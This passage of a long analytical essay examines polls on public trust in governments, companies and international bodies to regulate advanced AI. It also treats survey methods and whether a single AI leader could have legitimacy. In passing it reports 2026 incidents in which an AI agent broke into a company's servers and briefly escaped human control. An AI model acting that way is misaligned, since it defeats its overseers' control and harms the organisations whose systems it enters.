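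| AI is moving too fast | 71% (YouGov, May 2026) | 64% (AP-NORC, September) | No |

None of these opinions became clearly more common. The 2025 figure on control comes from Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) and refers to "unpredictable consequences" that people will ultimately be unable to control. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports 4,446 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 2 points. The fall to 62% may reflect different wording or chance, but it is not evidence that the incidents made more people afraid.

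The comparison on regulation is the most informative because Annenberg finished polling just as the first incident was becoming public, and both pollsters recruited their panels at random. The questions were not identical, but the results are close even by party. In both polls, 80% of Democrats wanted more regulation, while support among Republicans was 58% in the summer and 54% in October. The combined margin of error is about 4 points for all adults, so the incidents could have had an effect too small for these polls to detect.

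In a poll that began on 29 May, YouGov (2026) found that majorities in every party thought AI was advancing too quickly. Most Americans already held this view when the leaders of AI companies asked for a slowdown.

Polls about the political parties could easily give a false impression of change:

| Poll of 2026 | Trusts Democrats more on AI | Trusts Republicans more | Neither | Both the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
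| NBC News, 27 February–3 March | 19% | 20% | 33% | 24% |
| Fox News, 17–20 April | 51% | 46% | – | – |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 23% | 21% | 39% | Nearly 20% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 26% | 19% | 49% | – |

The Washington Times (2026) gives the dates and sample of the NBC poll, 1,000 registered voters, and Particle.news' *NBC Poll* gives its results on the parties. The increase from 33% to 49% in the "neither" column does not necessarily show that distrust grew over the year, because the share in ABC's own poll was already about half in April. The other two polls also report people who rated the parties equally, some of whom might have chosen "neither" in ABC's poll. In the Fox News poll, nearly everyone picked a party, so that result shows which party people preferred, not whether they trusted it.

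In ABC's polls, Americans were roughly split between the parties in April, but Democrats led by 7 points by October, a change that looks too large to be chance. The incidents may have contributed, since a Republican administration was resisting regulation at the time, but so may anything else that made Republicans less popular before the elections.

Views of AI can change quickly. In Annenberg's panel, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while opinion on regulation hardly changed. This may be because a data centre is a concrete proposal that might affect a person's neighbourhood, whereas few people will ever notice an AI agent breaking into a company's servers. Many people may also have already expected AI to escape human control, so news that it had briefly done so would give them little reason to change their answers.

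Confidence in particular companies may still have fallen. None of these polls asked about OpenAI by name, and trust in it could have dropped sharply without much effect on answers about "AI companies". In ABC's October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the largest share for any risk reported. The July disclosures may have raised that figure, but there is no earlier result from the same question for comparison.

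### Why people who doubt the government want it to regulate

In Fox's polls, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, and 77% thought it urgent that the government address AI regulation. Unless opinion shifted a great deal between January and May, at least 40% of voters held both views. Voters can consistently hold both, just as an airline passenger may think the aviation authority is slow and badly run and still not want airlines to inspect their own planes.

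Sometimes people doubt the government because they think it regulates too little. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, said the government was just going to "allow these companies to do whatever they want". She would presumably have told CBS that government policy will not ensure AI is used appropriately, and ABC that the government should do more.

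In February 2026, Pew found that more people had little or no confidence in the government (67%) than in companies (59%). This was true in both parties. But Pew asked about a different role for each, and support for regulation depends on whether people think companies can be left to regulate themselves. When Fox asked voters about this in December, 28% chose the industry, less than half the share who chose some part of government.

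Other polls also found that few people trusted companies to restrain themselves. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that 27% of adults trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in a 2026 poll by Bentley University and Gallup. In a poll of 2,257 likely voters for the campaign group Demand Progress, 18% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. Demand Progress's support for stricter rules and the high standard set by "adequately" may have lowered these figures, but even a generous allowance for both would leave most voters unconvinced. As early as July 2023, 82% of people in a YouGov poll reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. People who don't trust companies to regulate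 themselves may therefore want government regulation even if they don't distrust companies more than the government in general.

Distrust of whoever is in office explains part of the doubt about government. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by 20 points, and the share of Republicans fell by 9. Suppose that being out of power adds the same number of points, *e*, to distrust in either party, and that everyone's distrust also changed by *t* points over the period for other reasons. Then

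*t* + *e* = 20 for Democrats

*t* − *e* = −9 for Republicans

which gives *e* = 14.5 and *t* = 5.5. On these assumptions, losing the presidency adds about 15 points to a party's distrust. The calculation can't tell whether the other 5.5 points reflect a general loss of confidence or a stronger reaction to Trump than to Biden.

A 15-point effect is large, but it leaves most of the distrust unexplained. In 2024, 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government while their own party held the presidency, and 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in 2026, when theirs did. Even if every American's preferred party could be in power, a majority would probably still doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. The stability of Fox's results since 2023, under two presidents, and the large share of people who trust neither party suggest the same. In the AP-NORC poll, only about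 half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

In Fox's January poll, 57% of people who identified with Trump's MAGA movement were confident that the government could regulate AI, compared with 36% of all voters. Trust has also fallen since 2024 on subjects other than AI. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of adults with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about health care fell from 26% to 16% in two years. Trust fell particularly sharply among Democrats across the subjects the poll covered.

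None of these polls separates trust in the current administration from trust in permanent institutions such as regulatory agencies. National regulatory agencies did well in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, which hints that people may trust officials with AI more than they trust politicians. To test this, a pollster would have to ask about both in the same survey.

The remaining possibility is that people want companies and the government to check each other. In Fox's May poll, about half of voters wanted companies to have a great deal of responsibility and about half wanted the government to, while people in CBS's September poll wanted the two to share it. Americans who chose a public-private partnership in RAND's 2025 survey may have had something similar in mind. Fox's two percentages, 54% and 51%, add up to 105%, so they only guarantee that 5% of voters gave a great deal of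 responsibility to both. The true overlap is probably much larger, but people who want the two to share responsibility may not want them to restrain each other.

There is better evidence that many people want limits on the government's own use of AI. In the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48% said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, 24% said it should allow this and 28% were unsure. In the same poll, 68% wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety. At least 16% therefore wanted the government both to regulate AI and never to use it to choose military targets, and the true share may be much higher.

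Democrats were the clearest example of people who wanted regulation but did not trust the regulator. In 2026 they had less confidence in the government than Republicans did, and were much more likely to say it was doing too little. Their answers suggest that they accept the government's right to make rules for AI companies but expect the people currently running it to use that right badly. Their support for regulation would not automatically extend to an administration that took control of advanced AI systems itself.

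## Why surveys disagree about who is trusted

Between August 2024 and January 2026, five polls asked Americans whether they trusted their government or country to regulate AI. The shares who did were 7%, 31%, 35%, 36% and 44%. The polls differed in their wording, answer options and how they found respondents. Changes in opinion can't explain the spread, because Ipsos's 31% and Pew's 44% come from overlapping weeks in spring 2025.

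### Where trust begins on the scale

In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries, 32% of people in advanced economies had moderate confidence in their government to develop and use AI, and 26% had high confidence. For big technology companies, 34% had moderate confidence and 30% had high confidence. Counting moderate confidence as trust raises the share who trust their government from 26% to 58%, and the share who trust big technology companies from 30% to 64%.

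Both cut-offs are defensible because "moderate" was the middle of five answers, and some people may have chosen it to mean "reasonably confident" and others to mean "neither confident nor unconfident". A third method is to subtract the share with low confidence from the share with high confidence. The table shows the results of all three methods for the advanced economies.

| Organisation | Moderate or high confidence | High confidence | High minus low |
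|---|---|---|---|
| Big technology companies | 64% | 30% | −6 points |
| Commercial organisations | 60% | 23% | −17 points |
| Government | 58% | 26% | −16 points |

By the first measure, most people trusted all three, and governments were trusted least. By the second, most people trusted none of them, and governments were trusted more than commercial organisations. The cut-off also affects comparisons between countries. Governments in emerging economies scored 7 points higher than those in advanced economies if moderate confidence counts as trust, and 13 points higher if it does not.

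The answer scale also explains much of the spread in the American polls. Pew's 7%, from 2024, leaves out the 22% who had "some" confidence in the government. Including them gives 29%, close to the results from Ipsos, Fathom and Fox News. Fox's 36% already includes people with "some" confidence. The highest figure, 44%, comes from Pew's question about "the United States" rather than its government.

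### The role and the list of options

In the 47-country survey, people in both advanced and emerging economies had more confidence in technology companies than in governments to develop and use AI. When the same people were asked who should regulate AI, the order reversed, with 69% agreeing that governments or existing regulators should and 65% that the industry should. Part of the reversal may have come from the change in wording from "how much confidence" to "should", since people can want the government to do a job that they expect it to do badly. Zhang and Dafoe cite research by Aghion and colleagues (2010) in which people who distrusted others in general tended to want more government regulation, even when they thought the government was corrupt.

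Researchers also use the word "trust" for different things. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that the word could mean trust in a system's reliability, in the people who develop it, in institutions or even in a chatbot that seems human. Two surveys of "trust in AI" may therefore have little in common.

A ranking also covers only the organisations on the list. The US military ranked near the top in 2018, but the 47-country survey did not include militaries. Even when people rate each organisation separately, their ratings may depend on what else is on the list. Zhang and Dafoe showed each person five organisations in a grid. Microsoft may look better beside Facebook than beside a university, but because they picked the five at random, this contrast should not have favoured any one organisation much. In the 47-country survey,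 everyone rated their government alongside universities and hospitals, which may have made the government look worse.

Single-choice questions lose more information, because they record which organisation people prefer but not whether they trust it. Suppose everybody in one country trusts both the government and technology companies, everybody in another distrusts both, and 55% of people in each country slightly prefer the companies. A single-choice question would give the same result in both countries, 55% for companies and 45% for the government. Adding "none of the above", as RAND did, only partly solves the problem, because a person who trusts two organisations must still leave one out.

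### Opinions formed on the spot

Some people have no settled view to report. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse, compared the answers the same Americans gave to a survey in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers given four years apart matched about as well as answers given two years apart. If opinions had been changing gradually, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that a minority had firm views and that the rest answered more or less at random.

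Totals can look stable even when most answers are random. Suppose 30% of people have a firm view, evenly divided between yes and no, and the other 70% toss a coin in each poll. About half the answers will be "yes" each time, even though only 65% of people (everyone with a firm view and half of the rest) will give the same answer in any two polls. Real people without a firm view can also be influenced by how a question is described and the order in which questions are asked, so changing either could move the total a long way.

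Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions. Someone with a firm view may interpret the same words differently on two occasions. This could easily happen with a phrase such as "manage the development and use of AI". Under either explanation, differently worded questions should produce different results.

Many opinions about who should control AI are probably of this kind. In the 47-country survey, 83% of people knew of no AI law or policy in their country, but only 19% were neutral about whether existing rules and safeguards were good enough. At least 64% therefore took a side without knowing of any such law or policy. Some of them may have had good reasons, since a person who keeps seeing fake videos online has some evidence that the safeguards are weak.

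The 2018 survey asked respondents how much confidence they had in an international research organisation, such as CERN, to manage AI. Those who hovered over the name saw a note that described CERN as a European organisation with the world's largest particle physics laboratory and did not mention AI. About one in five respondents said they did not know. The rest gave a rating, but they may have been rating scientists or international cooperation. The note for OpenAI described a non-profit that "seeks to develop safe AI", which may have encouraged people to think well of it.

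There is little direct evidence on whether the same person would give the same answer twice. Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in research on attitudes to AI, and many repeated polls question new people each time. Country averages are fairly stable. The University of Melbourne and KPMG publish average ratings of AI safeguards in 17 countries for late 2022 and two years later. The correlation between the two sets is 0.91, but it falls to 0.74 without China and India, which had very high ratings both times.

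By comparison, the correlation between Pew's and Ipsos's figures on trust in people's own country or government was only about 0.3, although both firms interviewed people in early 2025. The comparison is rough because the questions and countries differ, but it suggests that changing the wording and sampling can alter the ranking of countries more than two eventful years do. Stable averages are still consistent with Converse's argument, because random answers cancel out in a large sample.

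### Hidden opinions in authoritarian states

People may also hide firm views, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. The problem is most serious where criticising the government is dangerous. In the World Values Survey in 2018, about 95% of respondents in China said they had a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the national government, but direct questions cannot show how many of them meant it.

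A list experiment lets people answer without revealing their own view. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. People in the first group read three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan", and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the second group do the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the national government". If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 2.1, the difference of 0.7 must come from the extra statement, so about 70% of people support the government.

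The method doesn't hide the opinion of a person who agrees with none of the four statements, because she has to answer "zero". Researchers therefore try to include harmless statements that nearly everyone partly agrees with. The method's estimates are also imprecise. With two groups of 1,000 and a typical spread in the answers (a standard deviation of 0.8), the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.8 × √(2/1,000), or about 7 percentage points. A direct question to all 2,000 people would have a margin of about 2 points.

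*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* reports on a web survey in China that included four list experiments, using common measures of support for a regime. On all four measures, more people expressed support when asked directly than when the list format concealed their individual answers, by between 16 and 22 percentage points. Wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents overstated their support most. This matters for surveys about AI because online panels tend to include too many young, urban and well-off people.

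Other studies have found both smaller and larger amounts of concealment, but many people in China evidently do trust their government. *Support for government in China*, by the anthropologist Jason Hickel, collects estimates from several list experiments. The earliest, by Wenfang Tang, found trust in the national government only 4 points lower than direct questions did. Later ones found 62% trust in national leaders, 66% confidence in the national government and 77% support for the central government. The study that found 77% for the central government also found 67% for local government, so people still distinguished between the two when their answers were hidden. But list experiments may not remove fear completely, particularly online, where people may suspect that someone is watching.

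Trends over time provide weaker support for this reply. The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?* discusses surveys by Harvard's Ash Center, which questioned more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016 and found that satisfaction had risen. If fear alone produced the high scores, fear must also have risen, which is possible. The article also gives reasons to doubt that high satisfaction reflects good performance. People who get their news from state media can sincerely report being satisfied while being badly informed.

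In the 47-country survey, somewhere between 65% and 90% of Chinese respondents reported moderate or high confidence in their government to develop and use AI. Subtracting 16 to 22 points for concealment would leave 68% to 74% if the survey figure was 90%, but 43% to 49% if it was 65%. The American figure was between 33% and 50%, so concealment could account for all or only part of China's lead.

Subtracting the full amount probably overcorrects, because it is safer for people to doubt the government's use of AI than its right to rule. Over 90% of Chinese respondents also said they had confidence in big technology companies, which they had less reason to fear. China's high scores on AI therefore probably reflect some real confidence, but they should not be compared point for point with scores from democracies. The same caution applies to scores from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

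When people hide their opinions, it is also harder to explain why they trust an institution. The political scientists Yang and Lü studied political trust in China and concluded that it is difficult to know in advance whether concealment makes a cause of trust look stronger or weaker than it is. Correlations that combine Chinese answers with those of other countries, such as the one between confidence in organisations and satisfaction with AI rules, may therefore be too strong or too weak.

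### Who takes part and who pays

Online samples in emerging economies tend to include too many well-off people, and the effect on results could be large. Across the 47 countries, 69% of people with high incomes thought AI regulation was sufficient, compared with 28% of those with low incomes. Imagine a country with nine poor people for every rich one and nobody in between. If its people answered like these two groups, 32% would think regulation was sufficient. An online panel with equal numbers of rich and poor people would put the figure at 49%, or 17 points too high. (The 69% and 28% combine all the countries, so the gap within a single country may be smaller.)

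Online panels don't fully explain the high scores in poorer countries, since Pew interviewed a random sample of Indians in person and still found that 89% trusted India to regulate AI. But people may be more polite about their country to an interviewer in person than in an online survey.

An organisation that pays for a survey can shape the questions and also influence how readers interpret the results. The report that KPMG helped to fund aims to encourage "trusted" adoption of AI, and treats low confidence in governments as an obstacle to useful public services. The Future of Life Institute treats public distrust as a reason to restrict advanced AI. If 42% of people have low confidence in their government to use AI, that figure alone does not favour either response. Publishing the full range of answers, as the University of Melbourne and KPMG do, at least lets readers choose their own cut-off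 for low confidence.

Researchers could measure a sponsor's influence on the answers by giving the same questionnaire to two random groups and naming a different sponsor to each. This would not detect bias in the choice of questions, which is probably the greater danger.

### A question about a single leader

A question about trust in a single leader would have to name the organisation, make clear that it had no close rival and say what it would decide. A pollster could ask:

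> Suppose the US government had AI systems that were better than human experts at almost all intellectual work, and no other government or company had anything close. The US government alone would decide who could use these systems and for what. How much would you trust it to make those decisions in the best interests of people in your country?

The answers could range from "a great deal" to "not at all", with a separate "don't know" option. Respondents would answer the same question about several other possible leaders, such as OpenAI, the Chinese government and a new international body, so they could trust all of them or none. A random half of the sample could read a version in which other governments and companies had equally good systems. If trust in an organisation were much lower in the version without rivals, people's trust in it would depend partly on having rivals that could restrain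 it.

No published survey appears to have asked such a question. The closest was the 2019 question to machine learning researchers about organisations that could "strongly shape" advanced AI, though not necessarily alone. Sargent and colleagues' questions about American and Chinese leadership in AI measured importance and concern, not trust. A person who fears China could give the highest rating to both without trusting the US government at all. Few researchers have studied opinions of such powerful systems. Biały and colleagues found that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans across most tasks, was "almost absent" from the studies they reviewed.

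## What the evidence implies for the legitimacy of a single leader

The surveys suggest a simple argument that most people would not accept a single leader's right to make the main decisions about advanced AI:

1. A single leader's decisions would bind people everywhere.
2. People accept such decisions as legitimate only if they trust whoever makes them.
3. In most countries, majorities do not trust any organisation that could become the leader.
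4. Therefore, no single leader would have perceived legitimacy in most of the world.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true, but each of them needs qualifying. The conclusion also concerns only perceived legitimacy, not whether the leader would have the right to decide.

### Whether a leader's decisions would bind everyone

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) count an institution as ruling if it issues rules and tries to secure compliance by penalising those who break them or rewarding those who follow them. An organisation can therefore rule people without an army or a parliament. Imagine that a Kenyan hospital depends on the only AI system that diagnoses better than its doctors, and that the American company behind the system can cut off anyone who breaks its terms of use. The hospital could refuse the terms, but its patients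 would then get worse care. Buchanan and Keohane describe a similar problem in trade. States have to join the World Trade Organization to take part effectively in the world economy, and joining means accepting many intrusive rules.

Step 1 is harder to apply to a leader that keeps its systems to itself, such as a government that uses advanced AI only in its own armed forces and issues no rules to anyone abroad. Foreigners would have good reason to fear such a government, but they would have no rules to obey, so their complaint would be more about danger than authority. Step 1 therefore holds best for a leader that controls other people's access to advanced AI or forbids them to build their own.

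### Whether acceptance depends on trust

Most research on why people accept authority concerns the law. In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyler argued that people obey mainly because they regard the law as legitimate, rather than because they fear punishment. He drew on telephone interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984, about half of whom he interviewed again a year later. In *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, Tyler (2006) describes legitimacy as a property of an authority that leads people to believe it is appropriate, proper and just, and so to feel they ought to defer to it.

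Trust is only part of what produces this belief. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, which Tyler co-wrote, divides people's judgements of a procedure into how the authority makes decisions, including whether people have a voice and whether the authority is neutral, and how it treats people, which includes trust and respect. Someone who loses a court case may doubt the judge's motives and still accept the ruling because both sides had a hearing and the same rules applied to each.

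A later meta-analysis of 64 studies from 1990 to 2018 found that people who saw an authority as legitimate were more likely to comply with the law. Fair procedure seemed to increase compliance mainly by making authorities seem legitimate. In studies that followed people over time, it predicted perceived legitimacy but had no reliable direct effect on compliance. These studies were about authorities that people already lived under, such as the police, so they do not show how a Nigerian would respond to rules made by a company in California.

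Tyler's theory also complicates a warning in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the seven-country experiment, that AI policies that conflict with public preferences may meet resistance. Lundgren and Tallberg cite Tyler to support the warning, but people who care about procedure may comply with rules they dislike, and may resist having rules imposed on them, even rules they would have chosen themselves.

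*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of research on procedural fairness, reports that people care enormously about how authorities reach decisions, but calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword". One danger is that a leader could win undeserved acceptance as legitimate by holding consultations that never change anything.

People may also go along with an authority because they like its results, are used to it or have no alternative. For example, drivers all over the world use GPS because it works, and few consider whether they trust the US military, which operates it. Even so, the EU built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on GPS.

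Good results do not give a leader the right to decide. Buchanan and Keohane say that recognising an institution's authority means having a reason to follow its rules whatever one thinks of each rule, as club members do once they have agreed to the club's rules. People who follow a leader only while they like the results have no such reason, and may stop when a decision goes against them. Results may matter more as a way of earning trust. Political scientists who analysed confidence in the United Nations across many countries found evidence that it depended on the UN's performance and on people's confidence in other institutions.

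Habit takes time to form, which a new leader would not have. Even people who have used the same chatbot for years are not used to its maker deciding who may have advanced AI. A lack of alternatives produces compliance faster, but that compliance comes from self-interest or fear, and it can end when interests change or threats stop being credible. Buchanan and Keohane expect compliance out of a sense of legitimacy to be more stable.

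Step 2 is therefore too strong. People can comply with a leader they distrust, and if they think its procedures are fair, they may even accept its right to decide. But this doesn't help the most likely leaders much, because foreigners cannot vote in American elections, nobody can vote the Chinese Communist Party out of power, and the public has no seat on the boards of most AI companies.

### Which candidates people trust

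The table shows the best available figure for each candidate and audience. Unless noted otherwise, the percentages for foreign publics and the EU's figure for its own public are medians across countries from Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*. Scores out of 3 are averages, where 1 means "not too much" trust and 2 means "a fair amount".

| Candidate | Its own public | Foreign publics | AI researchers |
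|---|---|---|---|
| A US company | 32% had at least some confidence in US companies to develop and use AI (2024) | Not measured | 43% on the same question (experts in the US, 2024) |
| The US government | 44% trusted the US to regulate AI (2025) | 37% on the same question | 43% had at least some confidence in it to regulate AI (experts in the US, 2024) |
| The US military | 55% trusted it to use AI (2024) | Not measured | 0.7 out of 3 (researchers in the US, 2019) |
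| The Chinese state | Between 65% and 90% had at least moderate confidence in it to develop and use AI (2024–25) | 27% trusted China to regulate AI (2025) | 0.4 out of 3 (2019) |
| The European Union | 54% trusted it to regulate AI (2025) | 48% on the same question | 2.0 out of 3 (2019) |
| A new international body | Has no public of its own | Not measured, except that 41% of Americans had confidence in a body like CERN to develop AI (2018) | 2.1 out of 3 (2019) |

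The foreign figure for the US includes Americans, but leaving them out could only lower it slightly. Figures in different rows often concern different roles, so readers can't use the table to rank the candidates. The Chinese public's score may be too high, because some respondents may have hidden their doubts.

For states, the evidence supports step 3, with the EU as a partial exception. In Pew's 25-country survey, majorities in seven countries trusted the US to regulate AI, and majorities in four trusted China. Majorities in 13 trusted the EU, the minimum needed to pass the test, but the EU is much further from building the most advanced systems than American or Chinese developers are.

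Step 3 is weakest for companies, the kind of organisation closest to leading in AI, mainly because nobody has asked people around the world about American companies by name. In the 47-country survey, most people in both advanced and emerging economies had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI. If moderate confidence counts as trust, and if people had American companies in mind, a US company could plausibly have majority trust in most countries. If only high confidence counts, it would probably fall short of a majority in most advanced economies.

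Universities came first in the same survey, and they are no closer to leading than the EU. People may trust an organisation partly because it makes few important decisions about AI and so has few chances to disappoint them. If so, it would lose some of that trust if it became the leader.

The table only partly supports the idea that trust at home does not extend abroad. China's domestic and foreign figures differ enormously, although they come from different questions. The gaps for the US and the EU are only 6 or 7 points, and in some countries, such as Nigeria and Israel, people trusted the US to regulate AI far more than Americans did. A bigger problem for a single leader is that foreign publics disagree with each other, so it could have wide support in Nigeria and India but very little in Germany.

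### Replies in favour of a single leader

A defender of a single leader could say that today's distrust need not last. A company whose systems cured several diseases might win over many people who now doubt it. *Legitimacy Politics* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) found that citizens' views of international organisations do change when elites publicly endorse or criticise them. But praise from politicians can make an organisation look more legitimate without making it more trustworthy.

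If a leader takes control before earning public trust, people who never come to trust it may be unable to remove it. The leader could instead wait for public trust before each increase in its power, but someone else would have to be strong enough to enforce this, so it would not yet be a single leader.

Another reply is that the organisations building advanced AI could hand control to a body that people already trust, such as a group of universities. But people who trust universities to develop AI in the public interest were probably thinking of research. A university that had to decide which governments could use advanced AI, and protect it from their spies, would soon make enemies and might do the job badly.

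The hardest objection to answer is that the argument applies equally to the present. If people distrust every leading company and government, then by step 2 none of the current rivals has perceived legitimacy either, so having five of them is no better than having one.

There are two possible answers to this. First, a company with competitors claims less authority than an organisation that decides for everyone, and its customers can leave, so it needs less acceptance. Second, more people may be able to find someone they trust when there are several options. In Mexico, 38% trusted China to regulate AI, 35% trusted the EU and 24% trusted the US. The share who trusted at least one of them is between 38%, if everyone who trusted the EU or the US also trusted China, and 97%, if nobody trusted more than one.

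Neither answer is decisive, because people often cannot choose whose AI affects them. A Mexican who uses only European systems could still be harmed by an accident in an American laboratory. Sargent and colleagues describe the common argument that competition gives companies and states strong incentives to put speed before caution. If that danger is great enough, one distrusted leader could be better than several distrusted rivals. But this safety argument would not by itself persuade people that the leader has the right to decide.

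### Why trust may depend on having rivals

A simple calculation shows how much trust could depend on the competitors and courts that restrain today's companies. Imagine a woman who thinks there is a 40% chance that a company's managers are honest and would behave well under any circumstances. If they are dishonest, she thinks there is a 75% chance that rivals and courts would keep them in line. She therefore expects the company to behave well with a probability of

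0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85

In a survey, she would probably say she trusts the company. If it became a single leader that no court could control, the second term would disappear and the probability would fall to 40%, even though her opinion of the managers had not changed.

Someone who thinks AI companies cut corners only because they are racing each other might instead trust a company more once it had no rivals. No published survey has tested which effect is larger.

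### Popularity, competence and the right to decide

A leader trusted by majorities in every country might still be incompetent or have no right to decide. Buchanan and Keohane offer a standard for judging whether it has that right, though they designed it for international institutions such as the WTO, not for companies or single states.

Buchanan and Keohane first reject three simpler tests of an institution's legitimacy. The consent of states is not enough, because many governments systematically violate their own citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to pass on. Consent by democratic states is better evidence, and Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution without it is illegitimate. But it is also insufficient, because weak states may have no realistic option to refuse, and democracies tend to neglect the interests of foreigners. The third test, giving everyone in the world an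 equal say, is not feasible because the world lacks the institutions and shared political life that global democracy would need.

Buchanan and Keohane's own standard begins with three conditions. The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. It must also have integrity, meaning its conduct roughly matches its stated goals and procedures. Their example of a failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq, while under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid kickbacks or illegal surcharges to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and UN bodies did not follow their own rules on accountability.

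The first of these conditions counts against any state that systematically violates basic rights, however much its own citizens trust it. Competence matters for the second, but an organisation could be the best in the world at building AI and still fail the other two. Popularity is not a condition, and public opinion matters mainly through the consent of democratic states, since voters can punish a government that keeps supporting an institution they reject.

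Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets the conditions, so Buchanan and Keohane add a requirement of openness. An institution that persistently withholds the information needed to judge it should be presumed illegitimate. Institutions must also let outsiders challenge the standards by which they are judged, not only report whether they have met them. This would be difficult for a single leader in AI, which would have good reasons to keep some things secret, since publishing the details of a dangerous system could help someone steal or copy it. The leader could still publish its rules, its reasons for major decisions and the findings of outside inspectors, but it would be tempted to claim that publishing these would be dangerous too.

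Buchanan and Keohane would sometimes excuse an institution that fails one or two of the conditions, provided that no better arrangement is feasible, having no institution would be bad enough, and the institution is able and willing to correct its faults. A single leader might claim this exception by arguing that the only alternative was a dangerous race. The excuse would be much weaker if the leader had itself blocked the alternatives, for instance by lobbying against a treaty.

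A single leader might pass these tests and still lack legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane say that a stronger conception of legitimacy, common in writing about states, is too demanding for global institutions because they generally do not wield coercive power. A leader that could force others to stop building AI would have that power, and would presumably need a stronger justification than the WTO does. In a later lecture, Keohane adapted the standard to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public, a description that fits the world as a whole fairly well.

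Companies raise a further difficulty because they cannot claim the consent of states at all. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that what counts as legitimate depends partly on the communities that must accept an institution's authority. An AI company today mainly needs the acceptance of its customers, its investors and the governments that regulate it. As a single leader, it would also need the acceptance of people who had never been its customers, and who might reasonably expect more from it than good service.

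### Consent to a shared international project

Some proposals would avoid a national or corporate leader by having many states build or control advanced AI together, through an international licensing scheme or a "CERN for AI". Consent would come mainly from governments, which would negotiate the rules and provide the funding.

Sargent and colleagues argue that Americans may see such cooperative arrangements as more legitimate than control by one government or private firms, although only a minority in their survey chose a multinational partnership. Chinese respondents in the seven-country experiment preferred national rules, so a project that needed China to join might meet resistance from the Chinese public as well as the Chinese government.

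The people who negotiated a shared project would probably overestimate its public support. Between 2017 and 2019, political scientists interviewed 599 leading figures in politics, business, the media and other fields in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the US. They compared the answers with those of ordinary citizens surveyed at about the same time. Both groups rated their confidence in six international organisations, including the UN and the WTO, from 0 to 3. The elites averaged 1.8 and the citizens 1.4. The gap was widest for senior government officials, at 0.6 points, and narrowest for leaders of civil society groups, at 0.2. In the Philippines, citizens had slightly more confidence than elites did. The elite sample included the kind of official who would draft a treaty on AI, though it was not random.

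Buchanan and Keohane's objections also apply to consent by governments. A dictatorship's signature would not show that its people had agreed, and a poor democracy might sign only because being left out would do it too much harm. People in countries outside the project would not have consented even indirectly. A shared project would still have one advantage over a national leader, since powerful states, according to Buchanan and Keohane, generally threaten weak ones less inside international institutions than outside them.

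Auditing could help people judge whether the project kept its promises. For Buchanan and Keohane, accountability requires standards, information about whether the institution meets them, and someone with the power to penalize it if it does not. An auditor who can only write reports provides only the information. It also matters whom the institution is accountable to. The World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donors, but not to the people its projects affect. A "CERN for AI" that gave votes in proportion to funding could easily have the same problem.

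Sharing power more equally would reduce this problem. For example, major decisions could require agreement from both the largest funders and most of the other members. But this would slow the project's decisions, which could be dangerous if a system had to be shut down within hours. Members could let a small committee order a shutdown and require a full vote to switch the system back on.

A right of exit would make consent more voluntary, provided that members could leave without suffering too much harm. A country that lost access to medical AI on leaving would be in much the same position as the Kenyan hospital. The project could promise former members continued access to its safer systems. It could hardly let them take a copy of the most capable one, because a state with a copy could become a rival, and a few such departures would restart the race the project was meant to prevent. Buchanan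 and Keohane raise the possibility of a treaty that lapses unless its members renew it, which would test consent at regular intervals without requiring anyone to leave.

Exit and voting rights would belong to governments, so they would do little for people whose governments don't consult them. Those people would have to rely on journalists and campaign groups in other countries, who could object on their behalf only if the project published enough for outsiders to know what it was doing.
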